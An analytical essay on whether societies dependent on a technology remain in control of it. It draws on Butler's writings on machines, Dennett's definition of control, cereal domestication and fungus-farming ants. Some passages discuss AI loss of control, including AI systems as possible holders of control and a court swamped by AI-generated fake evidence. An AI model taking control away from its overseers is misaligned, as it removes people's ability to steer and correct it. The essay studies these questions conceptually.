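# Whether a species that reorganises its way of life around a technology remains in charge of it

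## The question, and what it means to be in charge

A society that reorganises its way of life around a technology usually gains food, wealth or military strength but loses the ability to live without the technology. Farming peoples came to depend on their crops, industrial towns on steam, and modern cities on electricity and piped water. Archaeologists, economists and historians of technology have asked whether such societies still control the technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask the same question. Some answer that people remain in charge, some that the technology has taken charge of them, and some that nobody is in charge.

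The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) argued both sides of the question in the 1860s. He took it up as a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there. Late in 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in which one character defends Darwin's theory and the other attacks it. He also used opposing speakers when he wrote about machines, but put them in separate pieces.

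### Samuel Butler's two answers

Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to the editor of The Press on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. He proposes that machines are a new kingdom of life, which follows animals as animals followed plants and plants followed minerals. Machines have developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day. Butler argues that human use takes the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them and let the others die out. Machines also change much faster than animals do. Since people keep increasing machines' power and capacity for self-regulation, Butler concludes that people are producing their own successors. He expects people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to live comfortably, because machines will still need someone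 to feed and repair them.

Butler grants in the letter that people and machines need each other. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he writes, the loss of human life would be fearful; if humanity died, the machines would be as badly off or worse, since they cannot yet reproduce without people. He nonetheless ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If that is impossible, he argues, it proves "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". His case depends on the step from being unable to give machines up to being ruled by them, and he does not support it. By the same reasoning, the machines would be the slaves, since on his own account they need people at least as badly as people need them.

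Nine years later Butler developed the argument more fully in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds an isolated country without modern machinery. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by an unnamed Erewhonian whose readers rose up and destroyed their machines some five hundred years before the traveller arrives. The Erewhonian fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to act while they still can.

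He measures human dependence by imagining that every machine vanished at once, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing. All machine-made food would go too, as would all knowledge of mechanical laws, so people could build no replacements. He expects the human race would die out in six weeks. A few individuals might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys.

The experiment's result depends heavily on its terms. Every tool disappears at once, so none can stand in for another, and without warning, so nobody can adapt. The loss of knowledge then rules out recovery. The experiment shows that human beings depend on tools as a class, which was as true of a Stone Age band as of Victorian London, but it provides very little evidence about whether a society could drop one particular machine. The treatise's author partly concedes this when he infers that people cannot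 get rid of machinery altogether and asks them to destroy only as much of it as they can spare.

He also makes a narrower argument about steam alone. He says that reliance on steam has led people to multiply, so suddenly losing it would be like doubling the population overnight without any more food. This argument is much better because he names one technology and explains how people came to need it.

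The most quoted claim by Butler's author is that machines serve only on condition of being served. An engine that nobody fuels or oils will stop, or break apart and injure anyone nearby. So stokers, miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships spend their lives keeping engines running, and he asks whether more people may already be tending machinery than tending other people. Anyone who neglects the machines, or makes do with inferior ones, falls behind competitors who do not. This is a fair description of maintenance and competition, but it is misleading to call what the machines require their "terms", as he does. An engine needs coal as a lamp needs oil. People have to meet the condition if they want the benefit, but it does not follow that anybody set it.

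The treatise's author comes closer to the difficulty in a less famous passage, which compares an engine with its driver. The driver has the power to stop the train at any moment, but he can only want to stop it at points that others have fixed for him, or when something blocks the line. He obeys these people because they supply his food and warmth, much as he supplies the engine's. The author then asks whether the people who control the driver are any freer than he is. Butler's narrator, who is supposedly translating the treatise, omits the answer because, he says, the argument was obscure.

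In the novel, the treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the preceding 271 years. They settle on that figure after several years of wrangling over whether to spare a kind of mangle (a laundry press) that washerwomen liked, which they finally rule dangerous. A long civil war follows and reportedly halves the population. The party that opposes machines fights with every modern weapon it has and invents several more during the war.

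Only one writer in Erewhon makes a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He regards machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, fearing the rule of machines makes no more sense than fearing the rule of one's own legs. Butler had already made the same case in his own person in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), an essay published in The Press on 29 July 1865 and reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. There he calls it a mistake to treat machines as creatures with identities of their own, as "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, had done. According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, a London paper had printed an enlarged version of the original letter on 1 July 1865. Post to New Zealand took much longer than four weeks, so he must have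 written the rebuttal before the enlarged letter appeared.

Butler knew that the comparison with limbs has a weak point, which is that a machine often belongs to someone other than the person using it. A mill hand working at his employer's loom has not gained a limb in any sense that helps him. In "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler observes that the rich own far more of these limbs than the poor. A rich man can attach part of an ocean steamer to himself and go to England when he likes, while a poor man cannot leave the district.

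The comparison also does not settle whether depending on something means no longer being in charge of it. People depend on their legs, which they direct, and even more on their hearts, which they cannot direct, yet nobody thinks the heart is in charge.

It is hard to say which side Butler believed. In a preface to *Erewhon* dated June 1872, he denied that he had meant to mock Darwin and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he would not name. That warning applies to the treatise too, because a likeness between engines and animals, however many features they share, does not settle who controls whom.

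### What control requires

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a useful definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. He proposed that A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of its normal states A wants B to be in. The driver of a car controls it because she can make it turn left, turn right or stop when she wants. Her passenger may be going where he wants to go, but he does not control the car, because it would keep going the same way if he changed his mind. Control therefore requires being able to get what one wants now and also something different if one's wants change.

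Under this definition, a thing without wants cannot control anyone. A steam engine has no preference about where the stoker spends his day, and wheat has none about how farmers live, so the popular claim that wheat domesticated humans cannot mean that wheat is in charge of them. But people do not automatically control a technology that has no wants. They control it only to the extent that they can bring it into the states they want. If all the residents of a town want less traffic and cannot get it, the town has lost some control over its cars, even though the cars are not in charge. "Nobody is in charge" is therefore a third answer, and for technologies without wants it is the only alternative to human control.

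Butler's letter overlooks the distinction between causing something and controlling it, which Dennett (2019) later stressed in a lecture at Amherst College. He illustrates it with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot steer it once it has left the barrel, whereas the operator of a remotely controlled aircraft can correct its course until it lands. Machines have plainly caused enormous changes in how people live, but they could have done so without controlling anything. Similarly, the people who launch a technology cause a great deal that they cannot afterwards correct.

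Dennett's condition about wants is easy to apply to a plough but harder to apply to a thermostat. Engineers say that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. One can reply that the householder controls it, using the thermostat as her instrument, because she chooses the set temperature. That reply gets weaker as a system's behaviour depends more on goals that nobody chose in detail. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests looking at whether an AI system's actions vary systematically with its goal states, much as a person's actions, unlike reflexes, depend on what the person intends. Systems can differ in how much of this control they have, and it is control over their own actions, which is much less than control over anybody else. Still, whether the technology is in charge becomes a question of evidence for AI, while for wheat and steam one can rule it out by definition.

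In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of wants. They count anything that can set goals as a possible holder of control, including an AI system if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and they do not ask whether it is conscious. Unlike Dennett, they define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for instance, even if they want it every day and get it, because it would have come anyway.

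This definition does not require power over any particular thing, and that changes which losses count. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry despite his mastery of the field. Someone can also lose control without any other party gaining it. In another of their cases, a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer do its work. It has lost control of something it cares about, even though no AI system has taken control of the court.

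Chin and colleagues also include the setting of goals, whereas Dennett's formula takes A's wants as given. This matters if living with a technology changes what people want. The treatise in *Erewhon* says it does, and that a man "thinks as he thinks, and feels as he feels" because of what machines have made of him. A population whose wants had shifted to fit its machines could easily pass Dennett's test, but it is less clear whether it would be in charge in any sense worth having. But every want has a history, and a standard that disqualified wants for that reason would leave nobody in control of anything.

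Some social theorists would accept that last result. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who hold that political systems and public debate run on their own internal processes, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they mean by control. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A government that cannot order people to drive less, but can tax fuel and watch what happens, has real if clumsy influence over traffic. Calling that "no control" would mean finding another term to distinguish this government from one that can do nothing.

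### Four questions in one phrase

People who ask whether humanity is in charge of a technology are usually asking several things at once. The argument in Butler's letter looks stronger than it is because it runs two of them together. There are at least four:

- Can people steer the technology? Steering is the ability to change how a technology develops, or how people use it, in a direction they have chosen.
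- Can people exit? Exit means giving a technology up, whether by returning to an earlier way of life or by moving to a substitute. The exit cost is what a population would lose by doing so, in lives, wealth, security or knowledge.
- Whose interests does the arrangement serve?
- Which people decide?

A population depends on a technology when it would suffer grave loss if the technology stopped working or someone withdrew it. Dependence is close to having a high exit cost, but the two can differ because a failure is sudden and an exit need not be. A city that lit its streets and houses with gas would have been in serious trouble if the gas had failed one winter night, but over a few decades it could have switched to electric light and been better off.

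Piped water shows how the answers can differ within a single case. Nearly everyone in a large city depends on the mains, and if the supply stayed off, people would soon fall ill and begin to leave. Yet the city constantly steers its water supply. It can draw on another reservoir, change the treatment, dig up lead pipes, mend leaks, raise the price or restrict garden hoses in a drought. Exit depends on who is leaving and what they would switch to. A family in a fourth-floor flat has no well to use instead. The city could not return to wells and buckets either, though over some years and at great expense it could replace one source of water with another. The supply serves the people who drink the water and may also serve a company's shareholders. An engineer, a council or a regulator makes the decisions, rather than the households that pay for the water.

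So a population can be thoroughly dependent on a technology and still control it. People can also lack control over a technology they don't depend on, as villagers under a flight path may have no need of the aircraft and no influence over the route. But dependence makes it matter more who controls the technology. Dennett agrees with the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, and adds that loving one's strings involves protecting them from anyone who would use them to make one a puppet. A city can rely contentedly on its water main, provided that no besieging army or unchecked monopolist can shut it off.

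Whether people can give up a technology is a separate question from whether they direct it, so Butler's letter is wrong to infer "we are their servants" from "we cannot destroy the machines". The Victorians could not have lived without steam engines, but they were redesigning them every year. This does not show that they were steering well, or towards anything they would have chosen on reflection, only that their dependence did not settle whether they were in charge.

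People can likewise have their interests served without steering. The treatise in *Erewhon* considers the view of people who would not mind ending as the machines' domestic animals, since the machines would have reason to feed them well. Most of mankind, on this view, will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The treatise does not dispute that they would be comfortable. Its only objection is horror at being surpassed, which is a reason only for someone who already cares about steering for its own sake. The comfort would also last only as long as people remain "in any way profitable to the machines", and an engine that can stoke itself no longer needs a stoker.

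Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely decides what society becomes, underlies many disputes about steering. A determinist would expect steam engines to lead to railways and factory towns whoever governed. The opposite view, often called the social shaping of technology, holds that people select among possible designs and uses according to their money, votes, skills and tastes, so one discovery can lead to quite different machines and societies. An intermediate view is that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order but societies choose what to do with them. The treatise's author in *Erewhon* is a determinist of another sort, who believes that every human act follows from its causes as surely as a dead leaf falls in the wind. That belief is compatible with steering, since he urges a ban and his argument helps bring it about in the novel.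 Technological determinism is narrower and easier to test, because it implies that human decisions, whatever causes them, make little difference to the path a technology takes. A technology may also escape control because many people's decisions work against one another, as when rivals each adopt what none of them would have picked alone.

A species has no single will. It cannot want a technology to be in one state rather than another, so by Dennett's definition it cannot control one. We can check a claim that humans are or are not in charge only if we know which group or institution it refers to. Chin and colleagues allow that a company, a government or a research community can set goals and reach them. They cite the French mathematicians who, from the mid-1930s, published jointly under the name Nicolas Bourbaki and set out to reformulate modern mathematics. They also point out that one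 group may have control while another has lost it in the same situation, and that a group may lose control over small matters while keeping it over large ones.

Butler's "man", who tends the machines and is growing subservient to them, includes both the mill owner and the mill hand, whose positions differ. His Erewhonians were also divided. They gave up their machines when one party beat another in a civil war and then, in the narrator's words, "extirpated every trace of opposition". The winners could then steer the country's technology, but the washerwomen who used the mangle seem to have had no say over it.

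## How crops and the people who grew them changed each other

Cereal farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the southern Levant through south-eastern Turkey to western Iran. Archaeologists can trace it from a time when nobody depended on it. By the end, wheat and barley needed people in order to spread, and large numbers of people relied on the two crops to survive. Biologists call this coevolution, a process in which two populations each change because of the other. The change in the plants is domestication, the evolution of heritable traits that suit a plant or animal to life with a species that tends it, though scholars disagree about the definition.

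### How a wild cereal came to need people

According to *Grain Disarticulation in Wild Wheat and Barley*, the central stalk, or rachis, of a wild wheat or barley ear turns brittle as the ear ripens and snaps piece by piece, scattering the grain on the ground. Botanists call this shattering. In wheat, each piece that falls is a spikelet, a husked packet of grain shaped like an arrowhead, which works its way through dead leaves into the soil, out of reach of ants and rodents. Occasionally a mutation keeps the stalk from turning brittle, so the ear stays whole. In the wild such a plant leaves few descendants, because its seeds stay on the stalk, where animals graze.

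Harvesting reverses the advantage, favouring plants whose ears stay unbroken. When people cut a stand that is already ripening, the ordinary plants have dropped much of their seed, while plants with unbroken ears still have all of theirs. These plants therefore supply more than their share of the grain that people carry home. If people sow next year's field from that grain, a larger share of the new crop will have unbroken ears.

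A simplified example shows how strong the effect can be. At the start, one plant in a thousand holds its seed. Each harvest gathers all the grain from seed-holding plants but only half the grain from the others, and the next field grows only from harvested grain. The ratio of seed-holding plants to others then doubles every year, and after ten harvests seed-holding plants make up just over half the field.

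In this calculation, people only have to cut what is still standing and sow some of it. They don't have to notice the unusual plants or want more of them. But the result depends on how they harvest and sow. If they harvest while the ears are green, the ordinary plants have not yet lost any seed. If they let the field reseed itself from fallen grain, the next crop descends from the plants that shattered. Topping up the seed store from wild stands also slows the change. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) lists late harvesting, yearly resowing from household stores and, later on, systematic use of the sickle as the practices that would have favoured plants that kept their seed.

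Sowing also changed when seeds sprout. A wild plant's seeds germinate in batches, with some lying in the soil until conditions improve, so one bad season is less likely to kill them all. In a sown field, seeds that wait lose out to neighbours that sprout at once. *Breeding for reduced seed dormancy to domesticate new grass species* (2024) describes the loss of this delay as largely the result of unconscious selection too. A cereal that keeps its seed on the stalk and sprouts all together does very well in a field but badly anywhere else, because it needs people to thresh and sow it every year.

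Butler's machines evolved because people preferred some to others, whereas the first farmers could have transformed wheat without preferring one plant to another.

### How long it took, and how much anyone intended

Few archaeologists would have described domestication this way forty years ago. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, trace the idea of unintended domestication back to Darwin, who thought that people had slowly altered their crops and animals just by keeping the better ones and destroying the worse. In the second half of the twentieth century, archaeologists came to prefer the view that people recognised useful traits and quickly bred for them. Opinion began to swing back around 2009, and in 2010 the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller declared that a paradigm shift had taken place. Spengler and colleagues favour the slow, unintended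 account themselves, and their history of the debate is hard on the other side.

The evidence that cereals were domesticated slowly comes largely from scars on the joints of their ears. An ear that shatters by itself leaves a smooth scar on each joint, while an unbroken ear that someone threshes leaves a rough one. Archaeologists count both kinds among the charred remains at a site. Unusually large grains turn up at sites from 9700 to 8700 BC, but non-shattering ears become dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between about 7500 and 6300 BC.

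Whitlam and colleagues studied two settlements 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan, Sharara and el-Hemmeh. At Sharara, occupied around 9200 BC, and in the early levels of el-Hemmeh, the barley and emmer (an early wheat) were still wild in form. In the levels at el-Hemmeh from 7500 to 7000 BC, both were domestic. Yet the early, wild barley at el-Hemmeh already had grains almost as large as the later, domestic barley. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which reflect how much water a plant had while they filled, suggest that water was part of the reason. Larger grains had generally grown in wetter conditions, but water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size at el-Hemmeh, and the barley at Sharara was smaller despite being better watered. So some of the large grain size that archaeologists had attributed to early genetic change probably came from wild plants growing with plenty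 of water.

Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (*When half is more than the whole*, 2022) reject the scar counts as a measure of how long domestication took. Wheat has two copies of the main gene for brittleness, on different chromosomes. If only one has stopped working, the ear shatters at the top and holds at the bottom, so a single ear can leave both smooth and rough scars. The mixture in an ancient rubbish heap might reflect the week of the harvest or hot spring weather as much as any slow genetic trend. In twenty years of surveys in Israel, they never found a fully non-shattering wild emmer plant, but they did find stands of half-shattering ones. They argue that foragers could have spotted these and chosen them as seed. They also cite Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies, who concluded from an experimental study of einkorn, another early wheat, that domestication could have taken as little as 20 to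 200 years.

This is a serious objection to using the proportion of rough scars to time domestication. It explains the early levels at Sharara and el-Hemmeh less well. For emmer, Whitlam and colleagues used a more reliable sign, the angle of the scar, and found no domestic-type scars there, though emmer was scarce. But the evidence from el-Hemmeh doesn't show how long the change took either. More than a thousand years separate the site's wild cereals from its domestic ones, and the change could have taken a century or the whole of that time.

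Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, separates the speed of domestication from the question of intent, though both sides tend to assume that fast change was deliberate and slow change was thoughtless. He notes that the rapid change Hillman and Davies describe could have happened without anyone intending it, provided that people farmed efficiently. A slow process, meanwhile, probably involved steps that each required thought. Clearing competitors away from a wild stand brings no food until the following season. Sowing requires people to know where plants come from and to leave some grain uneaten, and improving the soil means trying something and watching what happens. On this view, early farmers made many deliberate choices about how to tend plants, and a new kind of plant was a by-product.

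This seems the most reasonable interpretation for cereals, though it may not hold for every crop. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (2025) contrasts grains with fruit trees, where people more probably chose larger and tastier fruit on purpose. For the question of control, the difference between tending a plant and changing it matters more than how many centuries domestication took. People who clear, sow and weed direct where a plant grows and how well, but they steer its evolution only if they have some idea of how it will change.

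### Rindos and the three kinds of domestication

The archaeologist David Rindos gave the fullest account of how farming could have begun unintentionally in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984). He wanted to overturn what he called the "paradigm of consciousness", the assumption that farming must have begun with a decision to farm. According to Yee's (1994) review of the book, his model requires neither a deliberate change in behaviour nor external pressure from overpopulation, and its main prediction is that domestication is much older than agriculture.

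Rindos divides domestication into three stages. In incidental domestication, people who do not farm eat wild plants and drop or discard some of the seed. This helps the plant spread, but it would survive without them, and its surroundings determine how abundant it is. Such gathering has a long history. Peleg and colleagues note that people at Ohalo II in Israel already had wheat, barley and oats 23,000 years ago.

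In specialised domestication, people burn grassland, cut back trees, and store and plant seed. They become the plant's main means of spreading, and their own survival starts to depend on the plant. In agricultural domestication, the plants evolve almost entirely on ground that people till and weed, and people and plants cannot do without each other. Rindos gives deliberate selection for higher yields a large role only at this stage. Through all three stages, he tracks the share of the available food that comes from domesticated plants, *d*/(*d* + *w*), where *d* is the amount from domesticates and *w* is the amount from wild sources.

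Rindos argued that people and crops domesticated each other. Spengler and colleagues quote his remark that one could equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Plants do not make choices, and his argument does not require them to. He meant that an evolutionary account can start from either partner and describe the same events, so it gives no reason to treat one as the agent and the other as the thing it shaped.

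### A model with two populations

Rindos's mathematics dealt mainly with diet. *Human-Plant Coevolution* (Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues, 2022) goes further and simulates human and plant populations that change together. The model has two feedback loops, one in population size and one in traits.

Each population grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the largest number that its surroundings can support. If *H* is the number of people, *r* their natural rate of growth and *K* their carrying capacity, then the number at the next step is

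$$H_{t+1} = H_t + rH_t\left(1 - \frac{H_t}{K_t}\right)$$

The carrying capacity is itself a sum. One part comes from the plant and equals the number of plants, *P*, times the average contribution of each, *u*. The other part, *b*, comes from everything else that people eat:

$$K_t = P_t u_t + b_t$$

The same two equations describe the plants, with people's weeding, protecting and seed-carrying in place of food, except that the available land limits how many plants can grow. An increase in either population can therefore support an increase in the other.

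The loop in traits works through types. Each population contains a range of types numbered from 1, which lives mostly without the partner, to *n*, which is the most committed to it. Plant types differ in their inherited traits. Human types differ mainly in behaviour, such as whether people guard the plants or store their seed. The success of human type *i* is

$$f_i = \frac{(n-i)\,b + i\,Pu}{b + Pu}$$

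Suppose there are ten types of people, from type 1, the least committed to growing the crop, to type 10, the most committed. If the crop can support 20 people and other foods can support 80, type 1 scores 7.4 and type 10 scores 2, so committed cultivators lose ground. If the crop can support 80 people and other foods 20, type 1 scores 2.6 and type 10 scores 8. Committed cultivators gain the advantage once the crop can support more people than all other foods combined. Types with higher scores make up a larger share of the population at the next step, but random variation keeps a few committed cultivators in the population even when they score poorly.

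The loops start to reinforce each other when growing numbers carry the crop past that halfway point. Committed types then spread, and because they usually do more for the partner than the others did, both populations grow again. Committed types may also be worse at living on their own. In the model's default run, an environment without people could support 100 plants of the most independent type but only 20 of the most dependent type. Once nearly all the plants are dependent, most of them would die if the people disappeared.

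Angourakis and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 combinations of settings. Full change in both plants and people required demanding conditions and was fairly unlikely. In other runs only the plants changed, or only the people, or both changed partway, or neither did, and a few runs cycled endlessly between commitment and release. Plants responded more readily than people. The size of the starting populations made almost no difference, but plentiful alternative foods for people were a strong obstacle to change. Most settings had tipping points that depended on all the other settings, which makes it hard to name any single cause of farming.

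To the researchers' surprise, the lock could form even when the most committed plants gave people less per plant than the independent ones did, 1.5 units against 3 in one set of runs. This is possible because the total matters, and many poor plants can provide more than a few good ones. So in the model, people can become committed to a crop even as each plant gets worse for them.

Angourakis and colleagues did not fit the model to any real site, and they built the switch at the halfway point into their formula for success as an assumption, so the simulations cannot confirm it. The simulations do show that a population can come to rely heavily on a crop without any person or plant in the model aiming at that result, and that such reliance is not inevitable. They cannot show whether foresight would have made a difference, because the people in the model have none.

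### What changed in people

Humans in the model change mostly in their behaviour, so it leaves open how far farming changed human bodies. The best-known genetic change concerns milk. All infant mammals make lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Most humans stop making enough of it in early childhood, but some keep making it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024), a study of ancient genomes, found that the main Eurasian variant for this trait showed the strongest sign of natural selection in the combined analysis. The variant began to spread about 6,000 years ago, with an estimated advantage of roughly 2 per cent per generation. Other mutations with the same effect arose separately among herders in Africa and the Middle East, according to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2025). Chance alone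 is unlikely to have produced the same trait so often among people who kept milk animals.

The timing is less certain than the selection. *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia* (2026) notes that many earlier studies detected the variant by statistically filling gaps in ancient DNA, a method researchers now consider unreliable for this purpose. It also reports that the trait was absent or rare in the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, and did not become common in Europe until after the Bronze Age. People had already been dairying for thousands of years by then. They probably managed by making yoghurt and cheese, which contain less milk sugar than fresh milk, as *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023) explains.

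For cereals, the nearest equivalent to the evidence from milk and herding is amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. People carry different numbers of copies of the gene for salivary amylase, and more copies generally mean more enzyme. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (2024) estimated copy numbers from 533 ancient genomes from western Eurasia. Hunter-gatherers tended to have fewer copies of the amylase genes than Europeans from the Bronze Age onwards, although some of the ancient groups were too small for firm comparisons.

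This trend began before farming. The gene was first duplicated between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago, according to estimates in *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health* (2026). *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* (2026) notes that the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who eat a lot of starchy roots, also have many copies. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* (2026) found about nine and ten copies in two ancient people from Japan, and infers that high numbers existed there before rice farming spread. The selection seems to come from starch, whatever its source, and farming gave many populations far more of it.

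Humans have therefore evolved under farming, but only modestly. Spengler and colleagues write that other researchers have challenged or disproved most of the standard examples in recent years. They regard the digestive enzyme amylase as one of the few clear human adaptations to life with cereals, and only in some farming populations. While wheat lost the ability to sow itself, its growers gained some amylase and could still eat other foods.

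### Whether wheat domesticated humans

The historian Yuval Noah Harari turned the usual story round in his popular history *Sapiens*. In a passage that *The Invention of Farming*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, quotes at length, he looks at farming from the side of wheat. Ten thousand years ago it was one wild grass among many, confined to a small part of the Middle East. It now covers about 870,000 square miles, nearly ten times the area of Britain. To get it there, people cleared stones, pulled weeds, dug canals, carried dung and guarded the fields against rabbits and locusts, and the work took so much time that they settled beside it. "Domesticate" comes from the Latin *domus*, a house, and Harari observes that the one living in a house is the human. "We did not domesticate wheat," he concludes. "It domesticated us." (He also argues that early farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers,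 which is a separate claim.)

Much of this is fair as description, since farmers did rearrange their days and homes around a plant. Angourakis and colleagues make a similar point more soberly when they write that cultivators have to keep to the crop's schedule, whose busy periods may clash with the right time to hunt or gather. Describing wheat simply as a tool that people picked up would leave this out.

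But the spread of wheat does not show that it controlled anyone. Weeds spread across the same fields against the farmers' wishes, which shows only that the farmers' control was incomplete. Some weeds evolved to look so much like the crop that farmers failed to pull them up, and rye and oats probably began as weeds before people grew them on purpose. Wheat also fails Dennett's test, however far it spreads, because it has no wants. Harari writes that wheat succeeded by "manipulating" people, and Spengler and colleagues use the same verb for maize, wheat and soya beans. The word is harmless as shorthand for "had traits that led people to spread it", but it cannot support a conclusion about who is in charge.

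Whether wheat *domesticated* people depends on the definition. Spengler and colleagues compared about fifty published definitions and identified nine conditions that scholars attach to the word, including benefit to humans, deliberate breeding, ownership and control. They keep only two, that the change is heritable and that it happens across a population, and define domestication as any such change that results from interaction with humans. This definition is broad enough to cover house mice and birds that have evolved to live near feeders, and they accept that it also covers people.

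Researchers have disagreed more sharply about whether domestication requires control, in a dispute that Spengler and colleagues summarise. In 2022 the evolutionary biologist Michael Purugganan proposed limiting domestication to relationships in which one species protects, provisions and controls another and then eats it or takes something from it. His definition includes certain ants that grow fungus, but excludes weeds, rats and humans. Charles Clement, who studies Amazonian crops, replied that control is not necessary and recommended another look at Rindos. Purugganan answered that he meant only the evolution that follows from one particular kind of partnership, and that control sets that kind apart.

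Purugganan and Clement may mean different things by "control". Early farmers decided where wheat grew, cleared its competitors and kept animals off it. If that is control, Purugganan can count early wheat as a domesticated crop. If control means steering the plant's evolution, Clement has the better case, because on the slow account nobody was doing that when wheat stopped shattering. But a definition of domestication that required such steering would exclude wheat, which everyone agrees is domesticated.

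Harari's claim is weak under either definition of domestication. If domestication requires control, wheat did not domesticate people. If it requires only heritable change, the claim could be true in principle, but the evidence is a few extra copies of a gene that responds to starch from any source. The settled living, digging and long days in the field that Harari describes are learned behaviour, and a farmer's child who grew up among foragers would have inherited none of it. Biologists would call such changes in an animal training or taming, and they distinguish both from domestication.

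### Breeding on purpose

Modern plant breeders do steer the evolution of wheat. Traditional varieties have tall stalks that tend to fall over when heavy fertilising loads them with grain. In the 1950s a programme in Mexico under the American agronomist Norman Borlaug crossed these varieties with short plants descended from Norin 10, a Japanese variety. The resulting semi-dwarf wheats stood up under the extra weight, so farmers could give them more fertiliser and harvest more. In the 1960s they spread to India and Pakistan and became the best-known crops of the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests from new varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. This is control in Dennett's sense, because the breeders got the shorter plant they wanted and could have bred for a different height if they had wanted one.

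Researchers can now do the same with shattering, the trait that began the process. Peleg and colleagues moved a single domestic gene variant into wild emmer and obtained ears that shatter only at the top. Other breeders hope to turn wild grasses into new crops, and *Breeding for reduced seed dormancy* proposes deliberately selecting for the quick sprouting that early farmers brought about by accident. But that accidental selection has left modern cereals with so little dormancy that in some conditions the grain sprouts on the stalk before harvest, a problem breeders are still trying to correct.

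None of this has made domesticated plants easier to give up. *Grain Disarticulation in Wild Wheat and Barley* puts the number of people they sustain at more than 7.2 billion. *Yuval Noah Harari's Sapiens and palaeo-romanticism* (2015) quotes Harari's estimate that over 90 per cent of humanity's calories come from the handful of plants that people domesticated in ancient times. A farmer can switch wheat varieties between seasons, and a country can, with more difficulty, eat less wheat and more rice or maize. But those are domesticated cereals too, so switching replaces one dependence with another of the same kind. The semi-dwarf wheats increased that dependence, since they yield best only with fertiliser and a reliable water supply.

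## How partners that cannot live apart settle the terms

Cultivated wheat cannot spread without people, and most people could not eat without wheat and a few other crops. Biologists call this an obligate mutualism, a partnership that benefits both species and without which at least one could not survive. Mutual need does not determine how the partners divide what they produce. Hom and Penn (2021), in *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene*, argue that biologists should treat dependence and benefit as separate questions. They point to cases of symbiotic "addiction", in which one partner depends heavily on the other but gains almost nothing from it. They also criticise researchers for rarely backing up labels such as "mutualism" with measurements of how well each partner survives and reproduces.

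### What ants and fungi lost

About 250 species of ant in the Americas grow fungus for food, and their ancestors reorganised their lives around this crop tens of millions of years before people farmed anything. Branstetter, Ješovnik and colleagues compared DNA from 119 ant species, 78 of them farmers, in *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* (2017). They concluded that fungus farming began in South American rainforests between 61 and 57 million years ago, among ants that had lived by hunting and gathering. The farmers brought dead plant material to underground gardens, where the fungus broke it down and turned it into food for them.

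The ants lost their independence first. Nygaard, Hu and colleagues (2016) found in *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* that the earliest farmers had probably already lost a gene needed to make arginine, one of the building blocks of protein. Their descendants get arginine from the fungus. Aanen (2010) notes in *As you weed, so shall you reap* that the ants also gave up meat. Nygaard and colleagues suggest that losing the ability to make arginine made farming irreversible. That may overstate the importance of one gene, since prey also contains arginine. But biologists know of no farming ant whose descendants went back to foraging. According to Aanen, some people have gone back, though only from a simple form of agriculture.

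The fungi stayed independent for about another 30 million years. Then, around 30 million years ago, one group of fungi became fully domesticated. It evolved swollen structures that feed the ants, lost key genes for breaking down lignin, the tough material in wood, and can no longer live without ants. Many farming ants still grow fungi that can live in the wild and interbreed with wild relatives.

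For half the history of ant farming, the ants depended on a crop that could live without them. Cereals such as wheat, by contrast, came to depend on people who could still live on other foods. Either partner can lose its independence first, including the one that does the farming.

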